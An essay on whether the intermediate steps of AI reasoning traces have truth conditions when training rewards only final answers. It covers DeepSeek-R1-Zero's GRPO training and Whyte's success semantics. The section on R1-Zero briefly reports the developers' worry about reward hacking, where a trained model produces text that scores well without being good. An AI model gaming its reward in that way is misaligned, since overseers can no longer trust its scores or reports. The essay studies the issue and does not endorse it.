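# What the intermediate steps of machine mathematical reasoning mean when only the final answer is rewarded

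## Reasoning traces, final-answer rewards and the question of content

A reasoning model is a large language model that works through a question in writing before it gives an answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the working may run to thousands of words and include false starts, small calculations and general claims. The text between the question and the final answer is the *reasoning trace*, and each statement or move in it is a *step*. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses "reasoning trace" for all the textual steps, including the final answer. The narrower definition is more useful for discussing training, which often checks only the final answer.

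Much of that training uses rewards. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and an update to the model then makes the text of the high-scoring attempts more likely, including any bad steps. A mathematical answer is easy to score because a program can compare "15" with a stored answer, whereas checking a page of argument requires a reader who understands it.

The lemmas and calculations in a trace look like claims that can be true or false, yet the reward that shaped them depended only on the final answer. One proposal is that they get their meaning from their role in reaching that answer, so that a step means whatever must be true for the answers built on it to be correct. A small problem is a good place to try the idea.

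### A counting problem

How many whole numbers n from 1 to 30 make n² − 1 divisible by 8? A sound trace might go like this:

1. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1).
2. If n is odd, then n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers. One of them is a multiple of 4 and the other is a multiple of 2, so 8 divides their product.
3. If n is even, then n² − 1 is odd, so 8 does not divide it.
4. There are 15 odd numbers from 1 to 30.

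The final answer is 15.

Step 2 contains a *lemma*, a general statement that a writer establishes or assumes in order to derive something else. This lemma covers every odd number, though the problem stops at 30. Steps 2 and 3 together make a *case split*, which divides the problem into possibilities and assumes each in turn. Step 4 is a *partial result*, a value or fact about this particular problem, computed on the way to its answer.

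These steps have different kinds of meaning. The lemma is a claim about infinitely many numbers, and the partial result is a claim about thirty. "Suppose n is odd" makes no claim, so writing it is not an error if n turns out to be even, and the trace drops the supposition a line later. An account of what steps mean has to cover all of these.

### Rewarding the answer and rewarding the steps

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put the two kinds of reward in one notation. Let x be the question and a the model's whole response. The *final-answer reward*, which researchers also call outcome reward, is

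$$r^{o}(x,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer in } a \text{ is right} \\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A *step reward*, or process reward, scores individual steps. Cut the response into steps a¹, …, aᴴ (Ye and colleagues cut at line breaks), and give each step h a score that depends on the question and on the text up to and including that step. The average of the scores then stands for the whole response:

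$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} r^{h}(x,a^{\le h}).$$

Developers often train a second model to supply the scores, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes two kinds. An outcome reward model takes a question q and a response x and gives a probability p = ORM(q, x) that the final answer is right. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. Anyone with a set of questions and answers can make training labels for the outcome model, but labels for steps are much harder to get.

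Uesato and colleagues paid people to label the steps. Annotators read the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. The instructions defined a major mistake as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. This definition combines two different criteria, truth and usefulness, and a step can state something false and still be useful.

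### Three more ways to reach 15

Suppose another trace, the false-lemma trace, replaces the lemma in step 2 with the stronger claim that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. This is false. At n = 3 the value is 8, and the claim holds for only 7 of the 15 odd numbers in the range (1, 7, 9, 15, 17, 23 and 25). But any number divisible by 16 is also divisible by 8, so the trace still accepts all the odd numbers, counts them correctly and answers 15.

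The two-error trace keeps the factorisation and the case split but makes two errors. In step 2 it excludes n = 1, where n² − 1 is 0, because 0 is supposedly "not divisible by 8", although 0 = 8 × 0. In step 4 it miscounts the odd numbers from 1 to 30 as 16, then subtracts the one exception to get 15.

The idle-remark trace copies the sound trace and adds the line "30 = 2 · 3 · 5" after step 3. The line is true, but the solution never uses it. A step whose removal or alteration would not change the answer is an *idle step*.

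The table shows the scores of the four traces under the final-answer reward and under two simple ways of scoring steps by hand. It leaves out the answer line.

| Trace | False steps | Final-answer reward | Steps with no false claim | Steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | none | 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False-lemma | 2 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Two-error | 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
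| Idle-remark | none | 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Both ways of scoring steps catch the false lemma and the two errors, and both give the idle remark full marks. But neither explains where the meaning of a step comes from. To mark step 2 of the false-lemma trace as wrong, the scorer must already know what the sentence means and compare it with the numbers, so a human step label takes the content of the step for granted.

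### Right answers from bad working

Real models write traces like these. Ye and colleagues give an example in which four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit, and the task is to find the fewest weighings that identify it. The model's trace starts by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins. The pans would not balance even if every coin were genuine, since one side would hold 3 grams and the other 8, so the deductions that follow are unfounded. The trace's final answer, 2, is correct.

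How often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning depends on the model, the problems and, above all, what counts as a flaw. Ye and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, and the language model Claude judged that 26.28% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) used human checkers and 146 olympiad-style problems. Models got 117 answers right, and the checkers found sound reasoning behind 49.6% of those. On one group of 31 problems, the models gave 13 right answers but no sound arguments. The checkers counted incomplete arguments as unsound, so some of the arguments they rejected may contain no false statements.

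The pattern persists in much stronger models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 hard physics questions in numbered steps. Of 154 right answers, 24 (about 16%) came with a false step. The study counted only false claims as errors, not gaps in the argument. In 8 of the 24 traces, the false claim was part of exploration or was later corrected. In 7 it was in a supplementary remark, in another 7 the answer held despite it, and only 2 traces had no valid argument at all. These numbers are somewhat uncertain, because physicists and a panel of debating models agreed on whether a trace contained an error only 79.3% of the time, and the lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases. The numbered solutions may also be tidier than the models' raw working.

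Some correct answers come from steps that cannot be labeled false. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such answers into six types. One type, "miracle steps", covers solutions in which annotators could not follow how the crucial step was reached. Readers have to work out what such a step means before they can ask whether it is true.

Ye and colleagues give a small formula for what the final-answer reward encourages. Let α be the probability that the model's working is valid, and let ε be the probability that invalid working ends in the right answer anyway. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and assume that valid working always ends right. The expected reward is then about

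$$\alpha + \varepsilon(1-\alpha).$$

A model can raise its rate of right answers by reasoning validly more often, or by getting better at reaching right answers through invalid working. Ye and colleagues take ε, the chance that invalid working reaches the right answer, to be small, as if this happened only by coincidence. Their own count fits poorly with that assumption. If 26.28% of right answers come from flawed working, then ε(1 − α) must be about 0.36 times α, where α is the share of working that is valid. A model whose working is valid half the time would need an ε of about 0.36, and an ε of 0.09 would mean that the working is valid only a fifth of the time. Much flawed working probably reaches the right answer for reasons other than luck. The false-lemma trace gets 15 every time because the false claim implies everything that the problem needs.

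*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) identifies false positives, solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning, as the main weakness of final-answer checking, though it notes that the MATH benchmark it used probably exaggerates them. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had measured trace error, the share of right answers with at least one wrong step, on school word problems. A model they trained on final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and a model they trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%, respectively. The raters disagreed a lot, and the first trace error ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% depending on whether both raters had to see an error or just one. The two models had similar final-answer scores, but the one trained on final answers alone seems to write false steps more often.

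### What would make a step true or false

The *content* of a sentence or a state of mind is what it says or represents. Its *truth condition* is how things must be for it to be true. "There are 15 odd numbers from 1 to 30" is true on condition that there are 15 of them, and there are. "16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n" is false but also has a truth condition. Philosophers distinguish having a truth condition from being true, and *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel, 2004) makes this distinction at the outset. A false lemma needs content as much as a true one does, because without content it could not be wrong about anything.

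*Success semantics* is a theory of where truth conditions come from. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). He described a chicken that refuses to eat a certain sort of caterpillar after bad experiences with them. Ramsey thought one might well say that the chicken believes the caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean just that its behaviour is useful if and only if they are. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes the general version by the philosopher J. T. Whyte, on which the truth condition of any belief is whatever guarantees that an action caused by that belief and a desire will fulfil the desire. The truth condition is a condition in the world, not the result of some particular action, and Dokic and Engel stress that it stays the same whatever the goal is. The theory has serious critics, and González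 de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that its problems remain unsolved.

Ramsey would have hesitated to extend his account of the chicken's belief to a reasoning model, because the steps of a trace are words. On that account, a right answer would count as the successful action, and a step would be true if the world is the way it has to be for answers based on that step to come out right. But straight after the chicken, Ramsey set this kind of belief aside and turned to beliefs that people express in words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019), he still explained these beliefs through their causes and effects, but included the words and their logical structure in the explanation. Nanay thinks that Whyte's extension of the theory to all beliefs fails, and would keep it only for the simple states that guide action directly.

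A much simpler view is that step 2 of the false-lemma trace is false because of what "divides", "every" and "odd" mean in English, regardless of how the model was trained. That seems right about the sentence as a reader understands it. It is less clear that this settles the sentence's role in the model's computation, where the same words might only be text that usually comes before a 15.

The final-answer reward gives all four traces of the counting problem a 1, so it cannot help decide between these views. The true lemma and the false one played the same role in reaching the answer, two errors together led to the same result as none, and the remark about 30 contributed nothing. This leaves open what, if anything, makes the steps true or false.

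## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: how a reward for the answer reaches every step

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025), a paper also published in *Nature*, describes the training of that model and a forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The forerunner is the clearer case for asking what intermediate steps mean, because its mathematical training rewarded only a correct final answer and the right layout.

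### The recipe

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict the next *token* (a word or a piece of a word) in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The text came from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, and included a lot of mathematics and code. Developers usually continue with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Guo and colleagues skipped that stage because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored.

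A short template prompted the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. A program then gave two rewards of equal weight, one for accuracy and one for format. In mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the answer matched a stored reference answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward depended only on the tags, not on the text between them.

The roughly 26,000 mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, and each had a number, an expression or an equation as its answer. The set excluded proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. So the set could include the counting problem but not a request to prove that problem's lemma.

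Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts across mathematics and the other subjects. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although neither change was directly rewarded.

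Guo and colleagues list step rewards among their unsuccessful attempts, but add that this does not show such rewards can't work. They write that it is hard to say where one step of general reasoning ends, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. They also expect a model that scores steps to invite reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds text that scores well without being good. These reasons are all practical and, like human step labels, assume that a step has content.

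R1-Zero also sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one trace, which its developers did not want. They suspect this happened because those were the two main languages of its original training text. For DeepSeek-R1 they added example traces that people and another model had rewritten to be readable, and a reward equal to the share of words in the desired language. In a test on a smaller model, the language became steadily less consistent during training without this reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

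Later published recipes mostly keep the answer reward and change other parts of training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still gives a reward of 1 for a matching final answer and 0 otherwise. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains a model to use tools in mathematics, also gives each whole attempt one rule-checked reward. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds rewards for exploration, because most attempts at a hard problem score 0 and give the model little guidance. None of these recipes rewards a step for being true, though the largest companies may train their current models differently.

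### Group-relative policy optimisation

The algorithm behind all of this is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict from any point in an attempt how much reward will follow. GRPO drops the value model and compares attempts at the same question with each other. One round goes like this:

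1. The model writes a group of G attempts at one question.
2. The program gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ.
3. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average r̄, in units of the group's standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

4. Every token in attempt i receives Aᵢ. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
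5. The updated model writes new attempts, and the round starts again.

For step 4, let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives a token, divided by the probability that the old model gave it, with the same question and the same preceding text. Let ρ′ be the same ratio clipped, which means held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for some chosen number ε. The gain from a token is the smaller of ρAᵢ and ρ′Aᵢ. Standard GRPO, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) sets it out before proposing a different kind of clipping, maximises

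$$\frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{g_1}{L_1}+\frac{g_2}{L_2}+\dots+\frac{g_G}{L_G}\right),$$

where gᵢ is the total gain from the tokens of attempt i and Lᵢ is the attempt's length in tokens. At the start of an update every ρ is 1, and the push on a token is simply Aᵢ times the direction in which its log-probability rises, divided by the length and the group size. The clipping limits how much one round can gain from one token. Guo and colleagues set ε to 10 when they trained R1, so on this formula a rewarded token stops gaining only when it has become 11 times as likely as before. They also subtracted a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, but they replaced the copy with the newest model every 400 updates, so the penalty limits the speed of the drift more than its distance. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits the penalty. *OR Else* (2026) keeps the group comparison and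 replaces the clipped formula with a different one.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. PPO's value model could have given different parts of a trace different credit, but only based on how promising they looked. Guo and colleagues argue that how promising a part is becomes very hard to predict in long traces when the only reward comes at the end, because later steps may revise or contradict earlier ones.

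### One update on the counting problem

This example uses a group of four attempts, whereas R1-Zero used 16. The sound trace, the false-lemma trace and the two-error trace all end in 15. The fourth, the 14 trace, contains only one of the two-error trace's mistakes. It wrongly excludes n = 1 but correctly counts 15 odd numbers, and subtracting one gives 14.

The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four attempts also earn the format reward, it adds the same amount to each and cancels out. The mean is 0.75. Three rewards lie 0.25 above it and one lies 0.75 below, so the standard deviation is

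$$\sqrt{\frac{3\times 0.25^2 + 0.75^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433.$$

Each of the three right attempts therefore has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 ≈ +0.577, and the wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433 ≈ −1.732. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. These figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* mentions. Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G inside the square root, which gives +0.5 and −1.5, but the wrong attempt's advantage is still three times the size of a right one's.

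The table adds up the advantages of the attempts in which each step appears. It assumes that the four attempts are equally long.

| Step | True? | Attempts that contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1) | yes | all four | 0 |
| 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n | yes | sound | +0.577 |
| 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n | no | false-lemma | +0.577 |
| 8 does not divide 0, so n = 1 drops out | no | two-error, 14 | −1.155 |
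| There are 15 odd numbers from 1 to 30 | yes | sound, false-lemma, 14 | −0.577 |
| There are 16 odd numbers from 1 to 30 | no | two-error | +0.577 |

The total is exact for the factorisation, which comes straight after the question in all four attempts. The other totals are approximate, because the same sentence after different text is a slightly different prediction for the model. Even so, it is odd that the true lemma and the false one have the same total, and that the correct count has a negative total while the miscount has a positive one. The false claim about 0 has a large negative total, as it should, but only because the 14 trace outweighs the two-error trace, where the same claim received +0.577.

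The signal from one group is mostly noise, but training over many groups would correct some of these errors. Two errors seldom cancel, so a model that keeps counting 16 odd numbers will usually get the wrong answer, and training will discourage the miscount. But the false lemma gives 15 every time, as the true one does, so the reward can't distinguish them however many times the model attempts this question.

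The size of the push also depends on how the other attempts in the group did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that nearly every attempt gets right or nearly every attempt gets wrong. If one of 16 attempts is right, it gets +3.87 on every token, and each of the others gets about −0.26. So on a question the model can barely do, a single lucky trace gets a very strong push, including on its bad steps. If all 16 attempts are right, every advantage is 0, and the update no longer distinguishes good working from bad.

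### Why useless text survives

The idle-remark trace contained the line "30 = 2 · 3 · 5", which played no part in the solution. Suppose the model writes this line in half of its attempts, and that it makes no difference to the answer. Attempts with the line are then right as often as attempts without it, so both groups have an average advantage of 0. By chance, the line will sometimes appear more in right attempts and become slightly more likely, and sometimes appear more in wrong attempts and become slightly less likely, but training has no steady tendency to remove it.

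Perhaps the attempts that factorise 30 are also more likely to include a check of the counting. The factorisation would then appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones, and GRPO would make it more frequent even though it doesn't help reach the answer. The update reinforces any text that correlates with reward, whether or not the text caused the reward.

The reward doesn't penalise length either, at least up to the limit of 32,768 tokens, which Guo and colleagues doubled late in training. Some versions of GRPO may even favour longer answers. *OR Else* cites an earlier method, Dr. GRPO, for the finding that the usual objective has a bias of this kind. The division by length in the formula can produce such a bias, since each token of a wrong attempt gets half the penalty if the attempt is twice as long. *Klear-Reasoner* argues for dividing because long and short attempts then contribute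 equally.

Text that makes a right answer less likely loses probability in training, and a trace that rambles past the maximum length never reaches its answer. But the reward cannot remove harmless text. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' report that R1 still reasons excessively on some simple questions.

Language mixing is probably another example. In the test on the smaller model, mathematics scores hardly depended on whether the language stayed consistent, so the answer reward did little to discourage mixing, and it could spread. Mixing may have helped slightly in coding. The developers needed a separate reward to control the language of the steps. By the same reasoning, they would have needed a separate reward to control whether a step was true when an error in it would not change the answer.

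### What this history fixes

In an influential argument in the philosophy of mind, Nicholas Shea holds that a history of feedback determines a system's task, and so what counts as success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this argument to language models.

The same behaviour can fit several tasks, so a language model's answer alone doesn't show which task it is performing. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard of it, a model might still answer "Warsaw". That answer would be wrong if the model's task were to name the capital, but right if its task were to predict what people would write.

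According to Shea, the process that made the behaviour stable settles it. This may be natural selection, a contribution to the system's own survival, or learning from feedback. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past, but its ancestors kept the habit because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches something else has failed. For a language model, the corresponding process is training. Learning to predict text reinforces probable continuations whether or not they are true. But when people rate a model's answers for honesty and helpfulness, the truth of an answer is part of why the model keeps producing answers like it. Williams concludes that models trained on such ratings can have truth-tracking tasks, and that models that have only learned to predict text do not.

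He does not discuss rewards that check an answer, but the argument seems to apply to them too. R1-Zero ends its traces as it does because attempts that ended in right answers earned reward. So its task on the counting problem is to say how many such numbers there are, and "15" succeeds only if there are 15. An answer of 14 fails, however plausible it is as a continuation of the text.

The reward can count as feedback on truth even though the program only compared the answer with a stored one. It's fair to object that the task might be only to match the answer key, since training would have reinforced 14 if the stored answer had been 14 by mistake. But human raters make mistakes too, and Williams still counts their ratings as feedback on truth. The stored answer is 15 because somebody solved the problem correctly. As with the frog, the exceptions do not change what the habit was for. This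 reply holds as long as most of the stored answers are correct.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use standards of correctness to reach a similar view in *Are Language Models Rational?*. A belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas imagining something false is no defect. In a model that has only learned to predict text, they argue, an internal state is correct if it helps with the prediction. Even if the state represents the world, a false representation would be no worse than a true one if it predicted the text as well. Training that rewards truthfulness can change this standard. R1-Zero's reward checked the truth of only one statement in each attempt, the answer, and it is a further question whether the steps must also be true to be correct.

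Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" late in training should determine whether a model's output has content, when most of the model's ability comes from learning to predict text. R1-Zero is a difficulty for this view, because rewards raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, which is more than a marginal gain. But the model could already solve some of the problems before any reward. Guo and colleagues also found that the same kind of training achieved little with smaller starting models, so much of what the reward brought out must already have been there.

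### Meaning borrowed from human text

That points to another source for the meaning of the steps, the large amount of mathematical English and Chinese that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on before the first reward. On this view "16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n" means the same thing in R1-Zero's trace as in a textbook, because it is a sentence of the same language. The reward changed how often the model wrote particular sentences, but it did not change what "divides" means.

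Grindrod defends a view of this kind, arguing that a language model's outputs can be meaningful even if its internal states are not. Many philosophers have asked whether such states satisfy a theory of mental content, and he agrees that those of a model that has only learned to predict text probably do not. But he thinks theories of linguistic content are more relevant. These explain how words and utterances get their meaning, often by appealing to a language that already exists. He applies two of them, Gareth Evans's account of naming and Ruth Millikan's account of why linguistic devices survive. On Evans's account, a model can use names meaningfully without being able to take the leading part in a naming practice, the part played by the people who keep a name attached to its bearer.

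This view is attractive for mathematical traces because it gives every step a meaning, including steps that don't affect the answer reward. The idle remark about 30 is true, the lemma is false, and "suppose n is odd" is a supposition, just as a reader would say. The view also fits how human solvers get their vocabulary, since most of them learned words like "divisible" from other people.

The standard objection is that copying a language is not using it. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which Williams retells, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can send back a sensible reply about coconuts but can't connect the word to a coconut. A language model trained on text seems to be in the same position. Grindrod replies that a model trained on bare text can still learn more than the text explicitly states. In one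 early language model, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", though nothing in the data marked any word as masculine or feminine.

The octopus argument is also less worrying in mathematics. Nobody has seen the number 8, and people learn most facts about divisibility from symbols and calculation, which a model also has access to. People first learned to count with fingers and apples, so there is still a difference between them and the model, but it looks smaller than it does for coconuts.

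A more serious problem for borrowed meaning is that the model's words may lose it during training. On Millikan's account, as Grindrod reads it, a word keeps its function because it goes on working between speakers and hearers. R1-Zero's reasoning had no such hearer during training. A program compared the last line with a key, and only the model itself read the earlier lines, as it wrote the next ones. If writing "wait" happened to precede right answers, training would favour the word whether or not there was anything to reconsider, and after enough updates its use could drift some way from ours. The penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model is a weak safeguard when that copy is also updated, and some recipes omit the penalty. The rewriting and the language reward in R1 partly restored the human reader. However, Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid first-person style mostly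 reflects their own engineering, so its "I" should not persuade anyone that there is a thinker behind it.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that a text-trained model can inherit the results of earlier human corrections, and its sentences may well have content, without any working way to notice and repair a new mistake. Its example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". The sentence has the same truth condition whether it comes from a calibrated instrument or from a model that writes a typical-looking number, but only the instrument has checks that would expose an error. The false lemma is a similar case. If its meaning is borrowed, it is just as false in R1-Zero's trace as on a blackboard, but nothing in the training would have corrected it as long as the answer came out as 15.

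The closer a trace stays to a language people use, the more its steps can borrow their meaning from human practice. Switching from English to Chinese halfway through an argument is not a problem, because people read both languages. If training continued until the traces consisted of abbreviations that people don't use, the steps would have no human practice to borrow from, and the answer reward would not have prevented this.

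## A counting problem whose right answer can rest on a false lemma

Success semantics derives a belief's truth condition from the success of actions based on it. If a history of rewards makes a right answer count as success, the theory can at least begin to apply to reasoning traces. Whether it can give truth conditions to the steps before the final answer depends on its details, which J. T. Whyte worked out in several papers in the 1990s.

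### Whyte's theory

Whyte's version has one principle for beliefs and one for desires:

- A state is a belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if P.
- A state is a desire for O if it tends to combine with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those beliefs were true.

Suppose Mary wants to avoid poison, and some state of her brain combines with that desire to make her push a plate away. Pushing the plate away would give her what she wants if the food contained poison, so the state is a belief that the food contains poison.

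The two principles are circular, since each kind of state gets its content from the other. To avoid the circle, Whyte looked for "basic" desires whose content does not depend on beliefs, and explained them by reinforcement. An outcome is the object of a basic desire if it ends the desire and makes the agent more likely to do the same thing when the desire returns. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, gives the example of chocolate. Getting some from the fridge ends the desire for chocolate and makes another trip to the fridge more likely. A glass of sour milk can also end a desire for food, but it doesn't encourage anyone to drink sour milk again.

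Whyte saw that this definition had counterexamples. If somebody slipped cherries into Prema's handbag and she never noticed, her desire to possess cherries would be fulfilled but nothing would be reinforced. Or she might want real cherries and eat good imitations, which would end the desire and reinforce her shopping habits although she didn't get what she wanted. To repair the definition, he asked which outcomes would go on satisfying and reinforcing however much her perception improved. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that what counts as an improvement depends on what Prema wants, so the definition again relies on the content of her desires.

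A recent proposal keeps Whyte's original definition but applies it to hunger, thirst and itches, which are simpler than a desire for cherries and are inclinations towards the agent's own experiences. A cherry-like taste ends the inclination to have it and reinforces the behaviour that led to it, whether or not the agent believes anything about the taste. Imitation cherries satisfy this inclination as well as real ones do, so they are no longer a counterexample. Content then builds up in levels. The simplest representations get their truth conditions from whatever would make behaviour satisfy the inclinations, for instance that there is an object ahead and that it is soft enough to chew. Those representations give content to new motivations, which give content to further representations, and so on. An agent can care whether a cherry is real only once it has some of these higher levels.

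Chandler thinks a construction in stages cannot work, at least in Whyte's form. Whyte's principle for beliefs covers every desire that a belief could combine with, so the basic desires alone don't settle what the belief is about. If the belief combines only with basic desires, they do settle it, but then the belief has no other desires to pass content on to. The proposal with levels seems to avoid this problem by letting the inclinations alone settle the first level. But the content at that level then cannot include a difference that matters to no inclination, like the one between real and imitation cherries. Something similar happens to the false lemma when a model is given only certain kinds of question.

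### From beliefs to steps

Reinforcement has a rough counterpart in a model's training, where a right answer makes the text that led to it more likely next time. If we replace fulfilled desires with right answers, Whyte's principle for beliefs becomes a rule for steps: *a step is true if and only if the answers drawn from it are right, given that the other steps are true.* "Answers" is plural because Whyte's principle covers any desire a belief could combine with, and a step can likewise help answer more than one question.

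The rule works well on step 4 of the sound trace, "There are 15 odd numbers from 1 to 30". Given that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 exactly when n is odd, the answer 15 is right if and only if there are 15 odd numbers from 1 to 30, which is also what the step means in English.

The idle remark, "30 = 2 · 3 · 5", is a harder case. The answer is still 15 if the model writes "30 = 4 · 7" instead, so on this question alone the rule would make the false version true as well. The remark gets a truth condition only from other questions, such as how many prime factors 30 has, where a model that relied on "30 = 4 · 7" would go wrong. So an idle step can have content, but only from how the model would use it elsewhere. If the model would never use it, the rule gives it no content, even though any reader can see what it means.

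### Errors that cancel

The two-error trace arrives at 15 because it wrongly excludes n = 1, which makes up for its miscount. González de Prado Salas gives an everyday case with the same structure, in which someone wrongly believes that the four o'clock train to London leaves at five but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. Whyte, and Dokic and Engel, reply that a single success proves little. A belief must be true if every action that could follow from it is to succeed, and a traveller with the same belief who looked at the station clock would miss the train.

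The same reply works for the trace, with one adjustment. The rule for steps includes the condition "given that the other steps are true", but in the two-error trace the other relevant step is false. We can't sensibly suppose it true either, because 8 divides 0 in all circumstances. The only option is to judge each step by other traces in which the remaining steps are true. A trace with the miscount and a sound treatment of n = 1 gives 16, and the trace that excludes n = 1 but counts correctly gives 14. Both answers are wrong, so the rule correctly classifies both steps as false.

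Nanay describes the general method as solving simultaneous equations. One belief contributes to many actions, combined with different beliefs each time, and its content is whatever contributes to success in all of them. "There are 15 odd numbers from 1 to 30" can help to show that 15 values of n work in the counting problem. It also gives the number of even numbers when combined with the fact that there are 30 numbers altogether, and the sum of the odd numbers, 225, when combined with the fact that they average 15. The condition common to all three successes is that there are 15 odd numbers in the range, so by this method that is the belief's content.

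The method fails if two errors always occur together. A model that counted one odd number too many for every upper limit, and always dropped n = 1, would answer every version of this question correctly. If it also never used either step without the other, nothing it did would distinguish the steps, and they would have a success condition only as a pair. We could just as reasonably treat the two lines as an unusual way of writing a correct count. Real models are unlikely to be so consistent, since they use words like "odd" and "divisible" in thousands of other problems.

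### What the trace leaves out

A true belief can lead to failure even when the person holds no false ones. In 1994 Robert Brandom objected that ignorance threatens success as much as error does. Someone may correctly believe that there are cookies in the cupboard, and have no false beliefs, yet still not get any because, unknown to them, the door is locked.

Whyte's reply, which he defended in 1997, was that an agent who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way. If the door is locked, that belief is false, so the failure does involve a false belief. Nanay thinks this leads to a dilemma. If no-impediment beliefs are whatever people need to be motivated, there may be none, because a person can lack the belief that the door is locked without believing that it is open. If they are whatever must be added to guarantee success, the claim that true beliefs guarantee success is true by definition.

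Dokic and Engel find the missing belief in the action itself. Someone who raises a glass is thereby in a position to know that it was not glued to the table, so that belief was already implicit. But González de Prado Salas points out that this supplies a belief only when the action succeeds. The theory needs a false belief when the action fails, and failing to lift a glass does not put anyone in a position to conclude that it wasn't stuck.

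Suppose a model is asked how many n from 1 to 30 make n³ − n divisible by 8. It reasons that n³ − n = n(n² − 1), and that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, so every odd n works. There are 15 odd numbers from 1 to 30, so it answers 15. Every step before the conclusion is true, but the correct answer is 18, because the model never checked the even numbers, and 8, 16 and 24 also work.

Whyte's reply is more convincing here than in the cupboard case. An agent in a kitchen faces an endless list of possible obstacles (locks, glue, exploding cookies), and it's implausible that anyone has a belief about each. The model's answer depends on one missing claim, that no even number works. One could object, following Nanay, that a model which never considered the even numbers has not denied anything about them. But it did write "so the answer is 15", which is false if some even numbers work, so the failure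 does go back to a false final step.

Other obstacles have nothing to do with mathematics. The trace may exceed its length limit or the stored answer may be wrong, and either can spoil any answer drawn from any step. González de Prado Salas's case against the theory centres on such shared obstacles. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling may cook pasta in it or use it to set a thermometer to 100 °C. Rotten pasta spoils only the first plan and a lot of salt only the second, so comparing the plans shows that neither condition is part of the belief. Very low air pressure spoils both. However many actions one compares, they may all share some obstacle, and the theory then makes its absence part of the belief's content. "There are 15 odd numbers" would then partly mean that the answer key is correct.

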